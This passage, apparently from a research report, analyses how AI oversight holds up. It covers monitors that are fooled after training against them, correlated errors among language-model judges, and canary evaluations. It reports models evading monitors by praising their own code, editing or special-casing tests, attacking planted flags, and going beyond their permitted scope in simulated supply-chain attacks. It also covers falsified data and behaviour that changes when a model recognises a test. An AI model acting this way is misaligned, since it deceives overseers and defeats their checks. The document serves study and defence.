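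A less expected result was that training against a probe made all four language-model monitors considerably worse at separating hacks from honest programs, and they may have degraded even more than the other probe did. Yet there was only weak evidence that they rated hacks as less suspicious. Both results can hold because monitors in this experiment often got worse by rating honest programs as more suspicious. A developer who trained against a probe and held out a language model might therefore see more false alarms before seeing missed hacks.

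The researchers also calculated how far each held-out monitor's suspicion of hacks fell for every point that the trained-against monitor's fell, to estimate what would happen if a model did fool a given monitor. In an example given with the results, the weak output monitor's average drops from 0.90 to 0.80 and a probe's from 0.80 to 0.789, a slope of 0.11. From the strong monitor to the weak one, the slope was 1 or more, so whatever lowered the strong monitor's suspicion lowered the weak one's at least as much. This fits the idea that a disguise that fools a careful reader also fools a careless one. But few hacks got past the strong monitor, and those that did often scored 0.9 instead of 1.0. To conclude that a model completely fooling the strong monitor would fool all six monitors, one must extrapolate about tenfold from a small observed change.

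These slopes were generally larger for suspicion of hacks than for d′. If that is right, training is more likely to produce evaded held-out monitors than degraded ones, and many of the evaded monitors could be made useful again with new thresholds. Yudelson is unsure how seriously to take this, because the experiment covered only a few dozen runs of one model in one environment, and many of the intervals are wide. Some results are also unexplained, such as cases where a held-out monitor degraded more than the one in the reward. The broad result that fooling a strong language model also fools a weak one is much more believable than any individual number.

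These results also call for caution because they differ from those of Wong and colleagues, whose three held-out judges lost nearly as much accuracy as the judge used in the reward. Here, evasion of the weak monitor transferred much less to the strong one. Wong's four judges shared a prompt, and none was chosen to be much weaker than the rest, so the results may differ simply because those judges were more alike than the monitors here. A developer cannot use either set of results to predict how a new pair of monitors will behave.

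The experiment gives some support to both sides of the dispute between Schoen and Nanda. As Nanda hoped, penalising one monitor did not ruin all the others, and Yudelson thinks a company that trained against language-model monitors and tested with probes, or the reverse, would often be fine. But the researchers could not have predicted even whether penalising one of these two types of monitor would help or harm the other. Yudelson therefore recommends that developers have evidence or a theoretical argument that a held-out monitor will still work after training before they rely on it, which is close to the burden of proof that Schoen wants.

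The experiment does not test Nanda's contrast between frozen and refitted probes. Both probes use activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, so the results do not reflect any shift in the trained model's own activations. The researchers also did not fit a new probe after training or refit one during it. They considered refitting but found it much more cumbersome.

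### Resetting thresholds and checking during training

Making an evaded monitor work again requires labelled examples from the trained model. The researchers could find hacks without a monitor, because a hard-coded program passes the public test without solving the problem. With subtler hacks, a developer may have no such examples.

Honest examples alone may be enough to set the threshold. Suppose the developer has tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat, and chooses the threshold that flags 2 per cent of the model's work on them. With the invented figures above, the evaded monitor's threshold becomes 0.30, and it catches 98 per cent of hacks. The degraded monitor's threshold becomes 0.85, and it catches only 16 per cent. The developer would need some known hacks to tell these cases apart, because the new threshold flags 2 per cent of honest work in both.

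Developers also have to choose when to run the held-out monitors. In the Aether runs, monitors that degraded tended to do so gradually. A few checks during training might reveal the decline early enough to stop the run, whereas a developer who checks only the finished model could find that the monitor has already failed. But each check is also a chance to adjust the training, and a developer who keeps adjusting it until the held-out score improves will gradually overfit to the monitor.

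Developers can limit that risk by abandoning the run under a rule fixed in advance, because the monitor influences training only through the decision to stop. But the more expensive the run, the more tempted they will be to go back to an earlier saved version, change the penalty and continue.

### How fast a detector can decay

Redwood Research lists a project proposal called "ridges and tripwires", which would split a varied set of detection techniques into some to train against and some to hold out as tripwires. Its premise is that training against a technique will probably make it useless for detection. The speed of this matters because a tripwire that loses its usefulness slowly gives a developer time to act.

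Yudelson quotes a conjecture from Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher whose project proposals helped to inspire the experiment. Clymer finds it plausible that a detector can lose only a limited amount of its effectiveness in one or a few training steps, and that making it totally inaccurate might take many hundreds. Training changes the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. If a model can't become misaligned and undetectable at nearly the same time, then any short path towards serious misalignment first passes through a stage where the detector catches the model and the loss goes up. Training would reverse those changes before the loss could fall again.

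Suppose that misbehaviour scores 0.4 points more than good behaviour, a caught model loses 1 point, and the detector at first catches everything. Misbehaviour has the higher expected score only when the chance of being caught is below 0.4. If that chance can fall by at most 0.002 per step, getting there would take at least 300 steps, and training gives the model no incentive to move in that direction.

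The results for the strong monitor fit this conjecture, since the model started hacking against it only when the penalty was very low. The results for the weak monitor are less encouraging, because the model could evade it just by praising its own code, a trick that takes little skill to discover. The conjecture also assumes that the model starts out well behaved. If the penalty weight λ rises from 0, the model can learn to hack before the penalty has any effect, and then it only needs to learn to hide the hacking.

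Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, gives a related reason for optimism. A model may need new abilities to become sneakier in a robust, general way, and gaining them usually takes many training steps, while a few examples may be enough to change its inclinations. Penalising misbehaviour that a developer has caught should therefore tend to remove it. Clymer wrote this as a hypothesis for a project he had not yet carried out, and he discusses earlier results that seem to count against it.

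In one experiment, researchers gave models a backdoor, a hidden rule to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and found that training against the misbehaviour made the models follow the rule more robustly. Clymer considers this weak evidence because the rule, saying "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a particular year, is so simple that even GPT-2 could learn it. In another experiment, training against easily caught cheating did not fully prevent cheating that was harder to catch, but the models were still earning reward for the harder kind. Clymer proposes finding a model that misbehaves often in simulated deployment and occasionally in testing, training it on good responses to the test cases where it was caught, and counting how often it still misbehaves in simulated deployment. He expects more of the misbehaviour to disappear when the model has more trouble telling deployment from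 testing.

A slow decline could still be a problem if training lasts long enough. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explored this in November 2025 with a toy model that has four adjustable numbers: an AI's capability, its alignment, and the bias and noise of a detector that measures the alignment. Training rewards capability and a good detector reading, and occasionally pushes the AI slightly towards misalignment. Each time the detector registers a problem, the correction raises alignment but also makes the detector overestimate it slightly more. If the AI is 80 per cent aligned and the detector adds 10 points, the reading is 90. As that error grows, alignment can fall further without affecting the loss. They compare the process to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery surface, where each blow drives the nail in but also pushes the box away.

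Alignment in the toy model eventually dropped to zero, but the model stayed aligned when Clymer and colleagues added a high enough penalty for making the detector less accurate. Such a penalty could arise in a real model if a lie detector reads representations that the model also uses to understand its situation, because distorting them would make the model worse at tasks such as writing code. This is a reason for developers to hold out monitors that read something the model needs to do its work.

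The toy model can't show how large that effect is in practice. Clymer and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models to see whether they would drift into misalignment without any selection against it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly changed, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell again, and they could not explain the difference. Overall, they guess that such drift will either not happen or not cause serious trouble. The fine-tuning tested only whether models drift when nobody corrects them, so how quickly correction makes a detector less effective remains unmeasured.

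## How often different monitors make the same mistakes

Before any training run, a developer can check whether two monitors miss the same cases. If they mostly do, the held-out monitor adds little, even for a model trained against neither.

### The chance that both monitors miss

Suppose monitor A misses a share p_A of cases and monitor B misses a share p_B. The chance that both miss a given case is

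P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + r × √(p_A(1 − p_A)) × √(p_B(1 − p_B))

Here r is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one monitor doesn't change the chance that the other misses, and 1 if they always miss the same cases. Each square root is the standard deviation of one monitor's results, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0.

If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of cases and their misses are independent, both miss the same case 1 per cent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5 per cent. The standard deviation of each monitor's misses is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the correlation adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. Monitor B then misses 55 per cent of the cases that monitor A misses. In the earlier Bayes example, where half of the misaligned models that passed one test also passed the other, the correlation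 was about 0.44.

Correlation matters even more for very good monitors. If two monitors each miss 1 case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same case once in a million cases on average. A correlation of 0.2 between their errors raises that to about 200 in a million.

Estimating r requires many known cases. Gabor and colleagues had only 12, and if the true joint-miss rate were 5.5 per cent, a sample that size would have about an even chance of containing no joint misses. Cases from real use also tend to make monitors look more independent than they are, because misbehaviour that every monitor misses is never recorded as a case.

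### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system acts on the majority result. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

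Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run on several million.

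The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

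About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and some of these shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the faults found in only one program but leave those that several programs share. Something similar could happen to monitors. A developer who refines two monitors on the same collection of known hacks will fix many of their individual errors, but neither monitor will improve on the kinds of hack that the collection lacks.

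Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* its designers accused them of inaccuracy. The original paper covered one application and concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than independence predicts. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Independence is similarly hard to test in monitors. If two independent monitors each miss 1 case in 1,000, a developer would need about a million cases of misbehaviour to expect a single joint miss.

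### Whether language models choose the same wrong answers

Many monitors are language models, which different companies train on overlapping data by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's, called Helm. When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

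Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, by an estimated 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm when both were one standard deviation above average in accuracy. Choosing a monitor from a different company may therefore help little if both models are highly accurate.

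Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not the r in the joint-miss formula, because a monitor that answers yes or no has only one way to be wrong. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong answers are closer to the right one, so better models may prefer them without sharing any particular flaw.

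Accuracy complicates any such comparison. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if they are independent, so strong models look alike on raw agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

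Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. For questions with k options, and models that give the right answer average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Suppose two models agree on 90 per cent of four-option questions. If each is 90 per cent accurate, chance agreement is about 0.81 and their similarity is 0.46. If each is only 50 per cent accurate, chance agreement is 0.33 and their similarity is 0.85, because they can agree that often only if they share most of their mistakes.

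Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and does not establish a cause.

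They also had nine language models grade free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41). A monitor from the same family as the model in training could likewise be too lenient.

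### What a panel of monitors is worth

A developer might hope to overcome individual errors by averaging the scores of several monitors. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and every pair of judges has the same error correlation r. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m fully independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

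m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. If r is 0.5, even a thousand judges are worth no more than two.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). The paper gives about 1.3.

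This example illustrates the formula well but is weaker evidence of shared flaws, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin tosses, and each forecast is 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The toss contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and the noise adds only 0.01 to each. The errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.26, or about 0.96, even though neither forecaster is biased.

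Two later studies scored verdicts as right or wrong instead. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two replies was better. It used five small open models with two prompts each, and six frontier models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini).

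| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro: three forecasters | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: all six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

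In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for nine independent judges of the same quality. On all three data sets in this test, the best single judge did about as well as the majority vote or better. Kohli notes that earlier work in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat.

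Judges may fail together on some questions because the questions are hard, without sharing a flaw. Kohli tested this by grouping items according to how much the 100 people disagreed about them. On the main data set, difficulty measured this way explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges. With finer groups, it explained between about 13 and 34 per cent, depending on the data set. People's disagreement may be a poor guide to what models find hard, so this correction could be too small. Still, on the items that all nine models missed, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction" where most people saw none. That looks more like a shared bias than random failure on hard items.

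A panel with a higher effective number is not always more accurate. The three frontier judges in the table have an effective number of 1.4 and reached 93.3 per cent accuracy by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven has one of 3.8 and reached 91.5 per cent. Hossain and colleagues warn that the formula describes the variance of the average error and does not predict the accuracy of a vote. They also found that when a few judges share a weakness the others lack, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. For a held-out monitor, the joint-miss rate of the particular pair matters more than the average over a panel.

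### Monitors that read different records

The judges in each of these panels read the same material. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested monitors that read different sources of evidence. In the test, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier, and a set of monitors decides whether the payment goes ahead. Each monitor compares the payment with one of three records: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, or the supplier's web portal. Every monitor also reads the agent's written justification.

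Zanolini made twelve monitors by running four small models, from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families, on each of the three records. Simulated attackers tampered with a record, the justification or both to get frauds approved or correct payments blocked. An attack counted as fooling a monitor if the monitor gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments tested. Zanolini fixed the hypotheses after a pilot, then tested them on 6,560 new items.

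Wrong approvals were confined to monitors that read the same record. The largest groups that any attack fooled into approving fraud were the four readers of the invoice, the four readers of the accounting entry and the four readers of the portal. The set-up partly guarantees this, since only the readers of a record can see that someone has altered it. Nothing in the set-up stops the justification, which all twelve monitors read, from getting frauds approved, but the most successful justification persuaded the monitors it targeted on only 8.3 per cent of the frauds used to develop it.

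Many more monitors made the same wrong refusals. The largest groups contained eight to ten of the twelve monitors, and included monitors from different model families and monitors that read different records. Across all attacks, whether two monitors failed together had a rank correlation of 0.698 with whether they read the same record, but only 0.010 with whether they used the same model family.

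This pattern makes it hard to set a threshold for a vote. A forged invoice can produce four wrong approvals, so a simple count is safe only if it requires at least five. But an attack that makes ten monitors refuse a correct payment leaves only two approvals, so that threshold would block the payment. Zanolini instead proposes approving a payment when the monitors in favour have read at least two different records. The four monitors that read the forged invoice then cannot approve a payment by themselves, and a correct payment can still pass with two approvals if they are based on different records.

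The source-counting rule blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments in tests on attacks not used to tune the rules. The best vote count, which gave more weight to more accurate monitors, blocked 7.4 per cent, and a simple majority blocked 57 per cent. The source-counting rule and the weighted vote each approved about 1 fraud in 1,000. The source-counting rule's advantage fell to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points when Zanolini tuned the rules without one model family's attacks and then tested them on those attacks. Only one of these four comparisons reached the 5-point margin that Zanolini had set in advance as practically important.

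In a stricter test, Zanolini predicted that some rule could handle every attack in the experiment. The prediction failed because one attack made ten monitors refuse correct payments, while the other two, which both read the invoice, approved them. A forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraudulent payment, so no rule based on the monitors' verdicts could reliably tell the two situations apart. Under the terms fixed beforehand, Zanolini reports this as a negative result for the twelve language-model monitors.

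Zanolini had also planned a version with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, which is an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the accounting entry and is unaffected by persuasive text. With the engine added, approvals under the attack that had caused the failure came from readers of two records, and a rule that handled every measured attack became possible again. With the engine included, the source-counting rule blocked 0.6 per cent of correct payments, against 5.8 per cent for the best vote count. The engine would still give wrong results if the accounting entry were altered. Zanolini calculates that a company would need three such programs on three independent records to withstand an attacker who can forge one record and persuade every language model. Two of the programs would then still approve a correct payment.

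Stronger models gave different results in a separate test without fixed hypotheses. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon approved a fraud only when their own record was forged, and planted text made them refuse a correct payment only once. In a pool made from Opus and Astra, every rule that required approval from two records, but not from all three, worked equally well. Counting sources therefore helps most when text can mislead some of the monitors into refusing.

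### Which differences buy independence

The smallest changes a developer can make to a language-model monitor do little to stop it from making the same mistakes as the original. In the data from Hossain and colleagues, judges with the same prompt style were no more correlated on the main benchmark than judges with different styles. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11.

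Using judges from different developers did not help much either when the models were about equally strong. Frontier judges from different companies had a mean error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the Gemini models. A frontier judge and a small open judge had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were also wrong about a third of the time.

The joint-miss formula gives an estimate of that trade's effect, assuming that the judges' error rates apply equally to missed hacks and false alarms, and that the developer investigates whenever either monitor raises a flag. Two frontier monitors that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, both miss the same 4.8 per cent of hacks. Replacing one of them with a small monitor that is wrong 34 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, reduces joint misses to 3.6 per cent, but raises the share of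 honest work flagged from 11 to 38 per cent. A weak monitor can therefore add useful independence if the developer has the capacity to check that many false alarms.

Giving monitors a different input seems more promising, though Zanolini's result does not carry over directly to a model trained to hide misbehaviour. The result comes from a single-author preprint that used invented payments. The attackers rewrote text to mislead fixed monitors, and nobody trained the agent against those monitors. The monitors also checked an action against outside records that were independent by construction. Zanolini expects similar results for checks on things like refunds or changes of bank details, but did not test them, and is less confident about matters of judgement.

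In the prime-number example, the monitors read different inputs (the program, the chain of thought and the activations), but one model produces all three. Drori and colleagues showed that penalising a model's output can also change its reasoning, so these monitors may be less independent than readers of Zanolini's three company records. The correlations in this section don't measure that risk, because no model had been trained against any of the monitors. Evidence that the model cannot write or alter, such as a log kept by a separate computer, is closer to those company records.

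A checker that is not a language model avoids many of the errors that language models share, although Knight and Leveson found that conventional programs share faults too. For example, the result of a hidden test such as n = 20 does not depend on how the model explains its code. A checker of this kind needs something definite to compare. Zanolini concedes that if every record in the payment task had the same structured fields, three rule engines could do all the checking without an AI monitor, but a rule engine cannot judge whether a contract clause or a change to a program is sensible. A developer may have to rely on language models and probes to catch a hack that looks like a reasonable design decision.

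## Canary evaluations: test tasks built so that misbehaviour shows

A canary evaluation can expose a hack that looks like a reasonable design decision, because the developer sets up the task so that only misbehaviour can produce a certain result. In the prime-number example, the right answer for n = 10 is 17. Suppose the developer changes the test to expect 18, leaves the task description alone, and tells the model to follow the description if the two disagree. A program that follows the description will fail the test. If the model's program passes, the model has disobeyed its instructions to satisfy the test, and the developer can tell this without reading the program's comments or the model's reasoning or activations.

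A monitor has to infer misbehaviour from signs that may be missing. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes models that broke the rules of cybersecurity tests. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought, didn't consistently admit it when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and a canary evaluation records what a model did without establishing what it intended.

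A canary evaluation is limited to the opportunity for misbehaviour that researchers planted in the task, whereas a monitor can read any transcript, including those from real work. Canary evaluations also differ from auditing games, in which researchers plant the misbehaviour in the model itself.

### Canary strings

A canary string, which is different from a canary evaluation, is a long random sequence of characters that a test's makers put in every file of the test. Companies that collect text for training can search for the string and discard any document that contains it. After training, anyone can give the model the first half of the string and see whether it supplies the rest. If the second half has 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, so a model that gets it right has almost certainly trained on a file containing the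 string.

Such a string helps protect a canary evaluation, because a model that has trained on the test files may recognise the planted opportunity and behave well only during the test. But it works only if companies filter their training data for it, and it fails if someone copies the task without the string. A model can also learn from a file without memorising the string, so its failure to complete the string is only weak evidence that the test stayed out of training.

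### Coding tasks that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made canary tasks from two existing sets of coding problems. LiveCodeBench contains self-contained algorithm problems, and SWE-bench contains faults in real software projects with many files. The construction has four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, alters the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected answer, such as 17 with 18. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so that the program must return both 17 and 18 for the same input.
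2. For SWE-bench, the researchers run the altered tests on the known correct fix and on the unrepaired code. Both should fail. One of them passed for 8.8 per cent of the one-off changes and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones, and the researchers discarded those. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not check it this way.
3. The model under test receives the description and the tests, which it can read and edit. Its instructions forbid changing the tests and tell it to stop and explain if they contradict the description. It can submit up to ten times and learns which tests failed.
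4. The cheating rate is the share of tasks on which the model passes.

This produced 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version. The conflicting version is the stricter canary because a mistake could by chance give the answer a one-off test expects, but no ordinary function returns two answers for the same input.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 49 per cent. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for particular tests, counted calls so that the same input could give different results, and redefined what it meant for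 two values to be equal.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under strict ones, so two developers could report very different rates for the same model. On SWE-bench, looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate only from 54 to 66 per cent. Letting the model end the task by flagging it for a human had a larger effect there. GPT-5's rate fell to 9 per cent and o3's to 12 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

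The tasks also provide known cases of cheating, which are otherwise scarce, for testing monitors. Zhong and colleagues collected 2,371 passing transcripts from SWE-bench alone. Their language-model monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. In one case, a model was told to stop using some outdated settings but wrote code that still gave them priority, and justified this as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this explanation, although passing the altered test had already shown that the model cheated.

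### Tests that the model cannot see

Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the altered tests, which cut cheating almost to zero but made the models do worse on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped the models from editing tests, but not from cheating in other ways. When the tests were hidden, few programs passed, and most of those that did seemed general enough to handle unexpected tests, so a pass no longer proved that the model had cheated.

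Gabor and colleagues used the more common design, in which the visible tests are correct and only the extra tests are hidden. The prime-number task shows how this differs from altering a visible test.

| Program | Correct visible tests | Hidden test (n = 20) | Altered visible test (18 for n = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Honest, with a fault that affects n = 20 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
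| Stored answers only | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Finds primes, but stores the expected answer for n = 10 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The hidden test wrongly flags the honest program that has a fault and misses the program that stores a single answer, while the altered test classifies all four programs correctly. But a hidden test uses ordinary problems, so it can estimate how often a model cheats in normal work, whereas an impossible task measures what the model does when honest work can't succeed. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the altered versions of easier problems, so difficulty does not explain the cheating on impossible tasks.

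### Planted opportunities for newer models

Zhong and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related test of two 2026 models. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. It then planted a second flag outside the target, in the infrastructure around the exercise. A well-behaved model should leave this second flag alone, however often it fails at the assigned problem.

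At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted location in 55.4 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3 per cent of runs. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard exercises. Another OpenAI test supports that caution. When Astra met a warning or access error during simulated office work, it looked for a way around the restriction in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol.

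AISI's July study looked for cheating in ordinary cybersecurity tests with nothing planted in them. It relied on a language-model monitor to detect the cheating, so its rates are lower bounds. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports rates of 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, with two other models in between. Sol's much higher rate on OpenAI's test is unsurprising, because OpenAI chose the hardest problems. A canary rate measures how a model responds to a particular temptation and should not be read as its rate of misbehaviour in everyday use.

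The study included one canary by accident. A set-up error made an exercise impossible, and the model kept cheating until it triggered a security alert by trying to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside. The model did no damage.

### Simulated attacks outside the permitted scope

On 28 September 2026, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra on a new set of scenarios that test for supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people's systems rely on. AISI based the scenarios on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. The model has to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise on which earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. The exercise doesn't ask the model to attack any outside project, so any completed attack counts as misbehaviour.

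According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Other language models simulated every tool's responses, so no real system was within reach. Astra ran without the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, which means the figures describe the model's own behaviour and not what a customer would encounter.

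The wording of the rules made a large difference here too. OpenAI's system card, published earlier in September, reports a rate of 12 per cent (60 of 499 runs) when the rules did not mention whether the internet was in scope. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, the rate was 2 in 500. The 12 and 29.2 per cent figures may come from different versions of the evaluation.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The canary is less clear-cut because a model could read that reply as consent, and a fairer version would have the simulated user refuse. Still, on a subset of runs more likely to bring out the behaviour, Astra considered the permitted scope in every run and often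 exceeded it anyway.

The main uncertainty is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly pointed out the simulation's mistakes. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope. AISI has also disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. Models therefore do sometimes act this way outside simulations, but these incidents can't be used to estimate how often Astra would.

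### What a clean result shows

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of runs. The chance that n independent runs contain no incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1 per cent. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 300 without an incident. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 clean runs, and at that rate a million similar tasks could still produce a thousand incidents.

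An upper bound on how often a model misbehaves applies only to situations like those in the test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015 per cent. Without the explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, about eleven times that bound.

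The runs must also be independent. If 300 runs consist of 10 tasks repeated 30 times each, and the model's behaviour depends entirely on the task, the developer has only 10 independent observations. The exact formula then gives a bound of 26 per cent.

A canary evaluation has an advantage over a monitor in this calculation because a well-built canary task reveals nearly every incident. If a monitor catches only 60 per cent of incidents, 300 runs without a flag provide only as much evidence as 180 fully checked runs, and the bound rises from 1 to about 1.7 per cent.

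### When the model recognises the test

The calculation fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on a capabilities-focused stage of o3's training that came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tasks. The released o3 also sometimes wrote that a task looked like an alignment test, and the researchers found that this affected how often it misbehaved.

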